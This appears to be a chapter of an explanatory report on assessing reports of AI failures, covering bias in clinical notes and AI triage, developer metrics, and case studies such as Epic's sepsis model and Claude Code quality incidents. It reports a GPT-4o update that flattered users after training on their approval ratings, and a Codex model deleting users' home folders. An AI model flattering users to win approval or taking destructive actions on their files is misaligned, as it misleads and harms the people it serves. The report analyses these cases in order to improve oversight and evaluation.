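That theory isn't especially likely, given how often these tools make mistakes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. Of these, 1.47% had no basis in the source material, and 44% of those errors could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing an invented sentence and a 12% chance of containing a serious one. Asgari's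 team tested experimental set-ups, so a particular product could be better or worse.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes an outpatient trial in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen fabricated information in the scribe's output, including drug allergies and smoking status that nobody had discussed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports similar findings from Healthwatch England.

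### How wording casts doubt

Even a complete record can be worded in a way that makes the reporter sound unreliable. The best evidence comes from doctors' notes, which resemble intake records because one person writes down another's account for colleagues who weren't there. *Beyond Words*, which proposes exercises for medical students, compares a note that a patient arrived "with 10/10 pain" to one that describes him as "stating he has 10/10 pain". The second wording can suggest that the writer doubts him.

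In 2021 Mary Catherine Beach of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues counted three possible signs of doubt in 9,251 notes from one internal medicine clinic: quotation marks around a patient's words, judgemental terms such as "claims" and "insists", and phrases like "she reports". All three were more common in notes about Black patients than in those about white patients. After the team adjusted for who wrote each note, the odds of quotation marks were 1.48 times as high and the odds of judgemental terms 1.25 times as high. Without that adjustment the ratios were 1.94 and 1.56, because some doctors wrote sceptically about everyone and happened to see more Black patients.

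Differences by sex were smaller. Notes about women had 1.22 times the odds of containing quotation marks, but the other two signs were about equally common for both sexes. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, an analysis of 1.8 million critical care records, found that physicians' notes focused more on emotion when the patient was a woman, though focusing on a patient's emotions is different from doubting her.

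These signs are imprecise. A doctor may quote a patient out of courtesy, and "she reports" is often routine. Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and ethnicity and clinician linguistic expressions of doubt*, found doubt in 71% of 54,936 hospital admission notes, so their list of terms probably caught a lot of ordinary phrasing. The odds of a note expressing doubt were 1.21 times as high for Black patients as for white patients.

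Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, used a much narrower definition. They trained a language model to recognise terms such as "insists", "malingering" and "poor historian" (a patient who gives a poor account of their illness) only where the terms cast doubt on the patient. In 13 million notes from one US health system, the model detected such language in about 0.7% of notes about white patients and 1.1% of notes about Black patients.

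Black patients had 1.29 times the odds of white patients of being described in language that questioned their credibility, after adjustment for age, insurance, addiction, serious mental illness, department and other factors. The odds ratio was higher for language questioning competence (1.50) than for language questioning honesty (1.16). Hispanic patients had about the same overall odds as white patients, and Asian patients had lower odds.

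No one in these studies checked whether the doubt was justified. A consistent gap across millions of notes is good evidence of bias overall, but Beach and colleagues accept that it can't show that a particular doctor was biased against a particular patient. They also had no data on the clinicians' race or sex. They found that terms for drug-seeking were less common in Black patients' notes, which doesn't fit a simple explanation of prejudice. Beach and colleagues suspect that doctors avoid those terms because they know the stereotype, but couldn't test this.

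Sceptical wording can also influence the next reader. *Words Matter*, a study of mental health records, cites experiments in which clinicians who read a stigmatising version of a case formed more negative attitudes towards the patient.

Intake staff can avoid much of this by attributing everyone's claims in the same way. "The patient says she answered no" is fair if the next line begins "The supplier says", but it is unfair to write that the patient "claims" and the supplier "confirms". If her account has gaps, Beach and colleagues suggest writing "patient is uncertain of some details", which doesn't discredit the rest of her account.

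### When software sorts the reports

An organisation with too many reports to read will probably use software to sort them first. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested how much writing style affects such decisions. Language models rewrote consumer complaints to a US financial regulator in 36 styles each, varying the writer's apparent age, education, class and location while keeping the facts. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

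On 1,000 complaints that Priest had held back for the final test, the groups differed by at most half a percentage point in how often people got money. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Group averages don't show this because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Some rewrites altered a fact, but the inconsistency persisted among those that two other models had checked and passed.

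Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut one system's education gap by 94%, but it reversed two of another system's gaps and didn't make either system's decisions more consistent. A reporting channel that rewrites people's complaints could therefore introduce a new bias while removing an old one.

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, studied whether models disregard what certain people tell them. In their game, a model must work out which of two urns a chip came from. It sees one chip, and a participant then reports the colour of another. The model must estimate *q*, the probability that the participant is telling the truth. The true value is 0.8, but the researchers don't reveal it.

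Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn and 30% of those in the blue urn are red. If *q*, the chance that the announcement gives the chip's true color, is 0.8, the chance of hearing "red" is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 with the red urn and 0.38 with the blue one. Hearing "red" should then multiply the odds that the chip came from the red urn by about 1.6. If *q* is 0.5, both chances are 0.5 and the announcement should leave the odds unchanged.

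The researchers varied only the description of the participant. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at high reasoning effort, discarded the report by answering exactly 0.5 for 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it gave any other estimate, it rated Black participants slightly more credible (0.85 against 0.81), so an audit of those estimates alone would have missed the problem. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report, and a larger OpenAI model discarded white participants' reports somewhat more often than Black participants'.

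Telling Luna to treat the description as irrelevant backfired, because it then discarded between 63% and 93% of each group's reports. Scoring models over twelve rounds and showing them each time whether the participant had told the truth worked better. The racial gap in trust then fell below 0.02 in four of the five set-ups tested. A channel that uses such a model would do better to delete irrelevant descriptions before the model reads the report than to tell it to ignore them.

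Not every test finds bias against people with less status. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, asked models to judge factual claims and changed only the job of the person who posted them. None of seven commercial models judged claims more skeptically when the person had a lower-status job. One openly published training method produced this effect, but it was under one percentage point.

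Filters for abusive language need more care, because people who report harm are sometimes angry. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. A channel that automatically deleted reports flagged as abusive could lose more reports from speakers of that dialect. None of these experiments used reports about AI failures, so they indicate what could go wrong in a channel but not how often it does.

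### Rules for triage

Triage is the first sorting of reports, by urgency and by what happens to them next. The assessor should first ask how bad things would be if the report were true, and then how likely it is to be true. *Physician Attitudes Embedded Within Electronic Medical Records* (Murphy, Grajeda Martinez et al., 2026) quotes a doctor who did this. A patient had told the doctor that she sometimes took whole bottles of Tylenol at once. The doctor wasn't sure this was true, and the patient's therapist didn't believe it, but the doctor still warned her emphatically that she could die.

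In *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022) imagine a patient who comes to a psychiatric emergency department with distressing suicidal thoughts. A risk model rates the patient's need as low because of an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and staff send the patient away before anyone has assessed how serious the present danger is.

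If reports are handled in order of severity, some people will exaggerate to have theirs handled sooner. A high severity rating should therefore lead first to a quick check, such as a phone call, rather than straight to a full investigation or a shutdown.

The first assessor needs to know what the reporter could have seen, but rarely needs her name, race or job title. For the woman with the wrong note, "patient, present at the consultation" is enough, and a colleague can keep her name for the follow-up. A reporter's writing style may still give clues to her identity. Sometimes identity is part of the evidence. If a voice system can't understand a man's accent, the assessor has to know about the accent.

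A second person should read every report that the first one rejects, without seeing the first reader's reasons. If each wrongly rejects 10% of sound reports and their mistakes are unrelated, both will reject only 1% of them. Two colleagues with the same training make some of the same mistakes, so it helps to pair people from different fields, such as an engineer and a nurse. The second reading will also let more unsound reports through, but that is acceptable because passing triage only means that someone looks into the matter.

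Finally, an assessor who discounts a claim should write down which claim and why, using the four questions for judging a discount as a guide. The reason should be specific enough that others can check it and the reporter can answer it, which "Reporter not credible" is not. If the assessor instead writes "She says the tool fails on night shifts, but she has only worked days," the reporter might reply that she covered six nights in March.

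### Good grounds for doubt, and how to test them

In that last example, the reporter had *no opportunity to observe* what she describes, which is the simplest good reason to doubt a report. The assessor can test for this by asking how she knows. If a colleague told her, the assessor should try to find the colleague.

*Contradiction by records* is stronger, but only if the record would have captured the event. An empty error log means little in the chest pain case, because the software doesn't log an error when it drops the word "no". A recording in which the patient says she has chest pain would contradict her. Before relying on any log, an assessor should check that it covers the right person and time, that nothing is missing and that nobody with an interest in the outcome could have edited it. *The downgrading of pain sufferers' credibility* (Rosàs Tosas, 2021) describes how doctors treat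 a lack of evidence as contradiction when they doubt chronic pain because tests find no tissue damage.

Murphy and colleagues quote a note in which a doctor handles a real contradiction well. The doctor had given a patient 90 oxycodone tablets a month earlier. The patient said he took one a day, but he had only four left. When the doctor pointed this out, the patient said that perhaps he took two. The doctor noted that he should still have had 30. The doctor's doubt was based on arithmetic, and the patient had a chance to explain. Murphy and colleagues still list the note among those that question a patient's credibility, so their counts evidently include some doubts that were reasonable.

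*Fabricated and coordinated reports* are harder to identify. Forty messages with the same wording might come from one person with a grudge, or from forty nurses using a template from their union. Coordination doesn't make the messages false, but it affects how the assessor should count them, because he needs the number of separate events that someone witnessed. He can ask a sample of the senders for something the template doesn't contain, such as the date of the shift and who else was on it, then compare their answers with the roster. For a consumer product, he can check that each reporter had an account and used it on the day in question.

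Varied wording no longer shows that reports are independent. Priest's software turned each complaint into 36 versions, and a competitor could flood a reporting channel the same way. But many honest people use a chatbot to help them write, especially in a second language, so machine-like prose isn't a good reason to reject a report.

### Reports made during or after a mental health crisis

Some people report that a chatbot harmed them while they were psychotic, manic or suicidal. Some illnesses impair judgement, so an assessor has some reason to be cautious, but can also be too quick to doubt these reports.

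Murphy and colleagues found some evidence that doctors more readily doubt patients with a serious mental illness. They compared one note each from 511 patients with such an illness and 511 without, matched by age, sex and race. Doctors questioned the credibility of 5.1% of the first group (26 patients) and 1.8% of the second (9 patients). These numbers are small, and the people coding the notes could often see the diagnosis, which may have influenced them. Doctors also praised or approved of the patients with mental illness about twice as often, so the notes weren't uniformly negative.

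Suppose a man reports that he ended up in hospital after a chatbot told him to stop his medication and agreed that his neighbours were spying on him. An assessor can check some parts of his account much better than others.

| Claim | Where to check | What may stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot agreed with him and told him to stop his medication | The full conversation, from his account and from the developer | How he understood the replies |
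| He talked to it most of the night for two weeks | Times of the messages | Whether it kept him awake or he turned to it because he couldn't sleep |
| He stopped his medication after its advice | His messages at the time, relatives, pharmacy records | Whether he would have stopped anyway |
| He had been well beforehand | Relatives, his doctor, earlier messages | Early symptoms that nobody noticed |
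| The chatbot caused the crisis | The order of the events above | Usually a good deal, in a single case |

The man may have been deluded about his neighbours and still be right about what was on his screen. The transcript can show whether he is, whatever his diagnosis. The assessor needs the whole transcript, because a developer might quote a message telling him to see a doctor while he shows a screenshot of one telling him not to, and both could be genuine.

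Relatives of the person who made the report can describe his sleep, his behaviour and when he began to change. They can also be wrong or have their own quarrel with him, so their word shouldn't automatically outrank his. The assessor should ask his permission before contacting them. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* (Blease, Salmi and colleagues, 2021) mentions patients whom a controlling partner could harm after reading their notes, and a call to relatives about a report could expose someone to the same danger.

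If he may still be at risk, someone trained should talk to him and listen to his answers before anyone starts investigating. In another of McCradden and colleagues' hypothetical cases, an app flags a patient's dark joke about the news as a sign of suicidal intent. The patient denies feeling suicidal, but the psychiatrist seeks a compulsory assessment anyway.

Staff should let the person reporting a failure read the intake record and add objections. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples’ experiences of suicidal ideation*, a study of emergency assessments, mentions a woman whose suicide attempt was recast as "impulsive", although she disagreed. Such descriptions often go unchallenged and can shape how the next clinician sees the patient.

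It also makes sense to offer a second interview once he has recovered, and to keep both accounts with their dates. By then he may remember some things more clearly and have reinterpreted others, so a change between the accounts isn't evidence of lying. If the conversation no longer exists, the assessor should mark the claim "not checked" and say who deleted it, because "unsupported" would suggest that someone looked and found nothing.

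## Weighing reports against the developer's metrics

An assessor may record a report carefully and find no good reason to doubt the reporter, but the developer may then say that its tests found nothing wrong. The developer is sometimes right, but in other cases its tests could not have detected the fault.

### The case for trusting metrics

Suppose a programmer gives an AI coding tool 200 tasks a week and the tool fails on 3% of them. He'll see six failures in an average week, but by chance he could easily see as few as two or as many as eleven. If a million people use the tool this way, about 20,000 will see at least twelve failures in any given week, double the usual number. Some will say online that the tool has got worse. They would be describing their own week accurately, but only someone with data on all users' tasks, including the successful ones, could see that the overall failure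 rate hadn't changed.

Memory also makes user reports less reliable. People who have read that a tool is declining remember failures they would otherwise have forgotten, and they may not notice that they have started giving it harder tasks. An offline evaluation avoids both problems because it runs the same cases on the old and new versions. Anyone who doubts the result can run it again. An A/B test with random assignment can also show that a change caused a difference, while a user can only guess at the cause.

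Even people who use a system all day can misjudge its effects. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cited a survey about model use in a risk report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the answers were little evidence about the overall risk. The survey had problems with its sample size and framing, and METR had found in earlier research that it was hard to get calibrated answers to similar questions.

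A developer with a good metric has a strong reply to a handful of reports. It is harder to establish that the metric is good, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both learned publicly.

### A flattering model that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

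The testers were mostly worried about tone and style, and they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for it either. The company therefore had to weigh two favourable measurements against the testers' vague unease, and it chose to launch, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the sycophancy clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version.

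The numbers in OpenAI's A/B test also came from people, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The update had added thumbs ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In effect, OpenAI trained the model partly to win users' approval and then tested whether users approved, so a flattering model would do well on the test.

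A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer when they read it. They may not know for weeks whether it was good for them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

Hindsight may also make the testers look wiser than they did at the time. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they raised similar concerns every time, their warning carried little information. OpenAI evidently thinks it carried some, because it has committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. A less drastic first step would be to ask the testers for examples of what felt off, turn those into a test, and hold the launch until the results are in.

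### Faults that came and went

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the three bugs that caused Claude's problems in August and September 2025, all in the infrastructure that runs Anthropic's models. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another, a server misconfiguration, corrupted some of Claude's text. The third, in a compiler, affected a small model called Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The bugs overlapped in time but affected different models on different dates.

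The programmer Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture" the decline that users had noticed. One reason Anthropic gave was that Claude can often correct a single mistake. If an evaluation scores only the final result, Claude can make a mistake, correct it and still pass, but a user would see the mistake and have to wait for the correction.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. A user who sent in the bad conversation therefore helped far more than one who posted that Claude had got worse. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for the "detailed community reports" that helped it isolate the bugs.

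The size of the problem depended on whether one counted requests or users. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour. But about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. As with HCA's refused days off, a small rate per request adds up. At a constant 0.8%, someone who makes 45 independent requests has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

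The reports were also hard to use. Anthropic said that each bug produced different symptoms at different rates, so the reports "didn't point to any single cause". It also said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. If that's true, any user who blamed heavy demand had noticed a real problem but misidentified its cause, so an intake record should separate what users observed from how they explained it.

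Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating users' feedback. The software developer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, thought Anthropic had drawn the wrong lesson. He was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one component of a program at a time, and by the plan to rely on yet more evaluations of the model. He has a point about the compiler bug, since a direct check of the faulty component could have caught it without anyone having to notice slightly worse answers.

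### Three changes that looked like one decline

About six months later, users again reported that Claude had got worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces the reports to three changes in the product, made while the underlying model stayed the same.

| Change | In force | What users got | Why Anthropic's checks didn't stop it |
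|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Answers that seemed less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for speed |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | The code passed human and automated review, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce |
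| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | The first evaluations showed no loss, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that people described very different symptoms because the changes reached them at different times. Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to tell from the normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems at first, partly because many employees were using a different version from the public one. Anthropic has promised to change that.

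Anthropic's tests had shown that lower reasoning effort reduced quality, so the problem was not really a failure of measurement. The company decided that the extra speed was worth it, and made the change because some users had complained that Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to have frozen. Reports from other users later led Anthropic to reverse the change. Most people had stayed on medium effort even after Anthropic told them how to switch, but this didn't settle the matter, because they may have been content or may just not have bothered.

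Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. The bug and the effect of the short-answer instruction were unintended. But the company lowered the default effort on purpose, knowing that answers would be slightly worse, and explained this in a message inside the product. That counts as intentional degradation if the phrase covers trade-offs. Users who said that Anthropic had quietly weakened the tool had a reasonable case that it was weakened, but were wrong about the secrecy, at least for this change.

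Many users were angry about how long they waited for an answer. Fortune (2026) quotes users who felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses, and LeadDev quotes a software executive who noted that the postmortem came roughly seven weeks after the first change. The delay may have been honest, but to someone with a broken session, "we can't reproduce this" sounds much like "this isn't happening."

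The most useful reports included something engineers could rerun. Anthropic credits the people who used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. Some users also took their own measurements. LeadDev describes a widely shared analysis, attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, which argued that Claude Code had moved away from researching a problem before acting. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, cites an analysis of more than 6,800 sessions in which the number of files Claude read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0.

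That analysis also found that Claude's reasoning had become about 67% shallower by late February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes. Either the analysis detected a different change, such as a feature that lets the model adjust how much it reasons, or the postmortem doesn't explain everything that users saw.

### When the evidence of decline was weak

Not every wave of reports uncovers a serious fault. In autumn 2025, users said that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had been getting worse since about the time a new model came out in mid-September. OpenAI's main metrics showed no problem, but the company took the reports seriously. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how engineers spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one. Employees switched to the same set-up as the public, and the team sorted through more than 100 issues a day.

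They found no large fault that would explain a steady decline, but they did find some older hardware that performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They also found that people were using the tool differently. When a conversation gets too long, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary, and accuracy falls each time this happens. A growing share of sessions included such summaries. A user whose conversations had grown longer could therefore have been getting worse answers from an unchanged model.

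An outside developer, johnzfitch, later found another fault, so this is not a clear example of unfounded reports. His *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a security feature, released on 1 October 2025, that removed settings some programs need to find fast numerical libraries. On certain machines, work slowed drastically without any error message. One of his test calculations took 11 times as long. OpenAI removed the feature from the tool in January 2026 and thanked him in the release notes.

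A dedicated OpenAI team had missed this fault in a week-long investigation. The fault affected only some set-ups and can't explain reports from September, so OpenAI's broad conclusion may still be right. But some users who said Codex felt slow after October had a real problem that the metrics hadn't shown.

The BridgeBench episode is a clearer case of bad evidence. In April 2026 the company BridgeMind announced that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% accuracy on the benchmark, and the post went viral. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first test had used 6 tasks and the second had used 30. By his account, the score on the 6 tasks common to both had dropped from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one extra fabrication. Okoth concludes that the data don't prove a deliberate downgrade, though the wider frustration had some basis.

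The timing weakens the claim further. By Anthropic's dates, the lower default and the memory bug had ended a few days before Okoth's article appeared on 13 April, and the short-answer instruction had not yet begun. BridgeMind therefore probably did its retest when none of the three problems was present. Its followers may well have been right that Claude Code had been worse that spring, but the benchmark wasn't a reason to think so.

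These cases can't show how often users are right, because a company has much more reason to publish a postmortem when it finds a fault than to write up a month of complaints that revealed none. The Codex investigation is an exception, and companies have probably run many similar investigations without publishing them.

### Epic's sepsis model

Outsiders can rarely check a developer's figures. Epic's sepsis model is an exception, because hospitals have both its scores and the records of what happened to their patients. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and the software alerts staff when a score passes a threshold. Researchers usually judge the model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing would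 give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, found 0.63. At the threshold the study examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while alerting on 18% of all hospitalisations. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later reported a pooled estimate of 0.65.

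University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. It therefore measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. According to a separate University of Michigan study (2024), some of the information the model relied on became available only once clinicians already suspected sepsis. An alert is of little use to a nurse who is already treating the patient for sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on (Tech Brew, 2021).

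In April 2020, before the study came out, nurses at the same hospital reported that the system was alerting too much, and the hospital paused the alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the number of alerts per day was 43% higher than three weeks before it, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The nurses were right about the volume. The count doesn't show that the alerts were less accurate, since the remaining patients were sicker, but even accurate alerts can overwhelm a nurse.

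Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, with a different definition of sepsis and the option for each hospital to retrain it on its own patients. The company told TechTarget that the critical studies were mostly about its first-generation models, which is a fair point. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The new version performed better than the old one at every site.

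The same study also supports nurses who complain of false alarms. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Sepsis affected only about 3% of visits, so most flags are false, as with the opioid risk scores. A nurse can therefore be right that nearly every alert she sees is false, even though independent researchers confirmed Epic's figure.

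What a hospital learns about a sepsis model's performance depends on how evaluators score its predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed the same patients in two ways. The usual method uses only the highest score from each hospitalisation. For patients with sepsis, it considers only the eight hours before onset, so it ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis tend to have short stays, which leaves less time for a false alarm. By this method, the AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked repeatedly during each stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. They tested the model without local retraining, so hospitals that retrain it may get better results.

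The definition of sepsis matters as well. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 for the same scores at the Mass General Brigham hospitals under three established definitions. The 0.89 fell to 0.75 when only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected, were counted. But it didn't fall when the cut-off was blood cultures or antibiotics, so the new version seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions than the old one did.

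None of these figures shows whether the alerts help patients. Adam Hart, the nurse who objected to giving a patient a large dose of fluid after a sepsis alert, told Scientific American that the patient had dangerously low blood pressure and a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys were failing. She may well have had sepsis, and if so, the alert would count as a success in an accuracy test, even though Hart believed the fluid could have filled her lungs.

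Reports and evaluation can also agree. UC Davis Health piloted a wearable sensor called BioButton that alerted nurses to changes in patients' vital signs. Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse who also criticised the hospital's sepsis warnings, said BioButton's alerts were vague and often led nowhere, and she felt that managers saw nurses who raised questions as resistant to technology. After about a year the hospital decided against adopting the device, saying it offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

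### How an average or a clean test can hide a fault

Suppose a system fails on 1% of tasks for 95% of its users and on 21% of tasks for the other 5%. Its average failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%, which looks acceptable. If it used to fail on 1% of tasks for everyone, the average has risen by one percentage point. A developer would need roughly 2,300 test cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual significance level. A few dozen cases from the affected group would be enough to detect that group's increase from 1% to 21%.

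The developer first has to know which group to look at, and reports can help identify it. Anthropic's automated tests and its employees' use of Claude Code both missed the memory bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. If several users had mentioned that Claude became forgetful after they came back from lunch, an engineer would have known to check sessions resumed after a break.

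A developer's tests can miss rare faults that users encounter every day. If a system fails once in every 1,000 uses, the chance that a test of 500 cases contains no failure is 0.999^500, or about 61%. The developer would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But if people use the system a million times a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day.

This calculation assumes that the test cases resemble real use, which they may not. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computer and run it without its protections. While trying to set up a temporary folder, the model would delete the user's home folder by mistake. A developer that tested the model only with the protections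 on could miss this failure no matter how many cases it ran. OpenAI was right not to wait for more reports, because losing a home folder is serious and the reports were specific enough to check.

### How far a few reports should shift the verdict

An assessor can use Bayes' rule to combine three reports of a fault with a clean test result. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new version has a serious fault, so the odds are 2 to 98. Suppose also that reports are independent and that each is six times as likely to arrive if the fault exists as if it doesn't. Each report then multiplies the odds by six. The developer also has a test that a sound system passes 98% of the time and a faulty one 80%.

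| Evidence | Odds of a fault | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 98 | 2% |
| One report | 12 to 98 | 11% |
| Two reports | 72 to 98 | 42% |
| Three reports | 432 to 98 | 82% |
| Three reports and a passed test | 346 to 96 | 78% |

After one report, the system is still probably fine, so the assessor should make a quick check but has no grounds for switching it off. After three, a fault is much more likely than not. The passed test barely changes this, because a faulty system would pass 80% of the time and a working one 98%. The strength of the test as evidence depends on the ratio of those two rates, not on the 98% alone.

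A better test would deserve more weight. If a faulty system passed only 10% of the time, a pass would lower the probability of a fault from 82% to 31%. A developer can legitimately answer three credible reports with a metric only if it knows how often its test would miss the reported fault.

Copied reports add much less. Suppose a user has a 6% chance of reporting a problem in a particular week if the fault exists and a 1% chance if it doesn't. A post saying that the system has got worse goes viral, and 10% of the people who see it repeat the claim whatever their own experience. A user who has seen the post has about a 15% chance of reporting a problem if the fault exists and an 11% chance if it doesn't, so a report from that user is only about 1.4 times as likely if the fault exists. One original report followed by two from users who have seen the post gives a probability of about 20%, compared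 with 82% for three independent reports.

The factor of six is the weakest part of the example. If a system has millions of users, at least three will complain about almost anything in a given week, so three vague reports would hardly change the odds. The factor should be much higher for a report with details that would be hard to explain without the fault, such as a saved session in which Claude forgets why it edited a file. The starting figure of 2% is a judgement too, and it should probably be higher just after a major update than after months without changes.

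### Questions to ask of a reassuring metric

When a developer answers a report with a good figure, the assessor can put these questions to it.

1. **Would the test have failed if the report were true?** The developer can find out by creating the fault on purpose and running the test. Anthropic did something similar with its code review after the memory bug. When it gave the faulty code to two of its models, along with the related code they needed, the newer one found the bug and the older one didn't.
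2. **Did the test use what the reporter used?** This includes the version, the settings and the hardware, and whether the session was new or hours old.
3. **What does the figure count?** A low failure rate per request, per shift or per alert can mean that most people have had a failure.
4. **What is the figure for people in the reporter's situation?** If the developer has only an average, it doesn't know.
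5. **How small a change could the test detect?** "No significant difference" from 200 cases is compatible with a fault that affects thousands of people a day.
6. **Who defined success, and from what moment?** Epic's first AUROC was correct for sepsis that clinicians had already recognised, but hospitals were buying an early warning.
7. **Did the developer also train or manage towards this figure?** GPT-4o's approval ratings were a poor check on a model that had learned from approval ratings. The same would be true of a falling number of complaints at a hospital that had told its managers to reduce complaints.

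## Finding patterns across many reports

One person's report can show that an AI system failed her, but not whether it fails people like her more often than it fails others. If a bank's software turns down a Black applicant with sound finances, she can't tell from her own refusal whether the software is biased, but an analyst who combines many applicants' reports sometimes can.

### Reports about one system, combined over time

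*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find patterns across many reports. People affected by a particular system report their experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports as they arrive to learn how the system behaves, and takes action when certain results appear. As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no such public scheme in mainstream use for an AI system.

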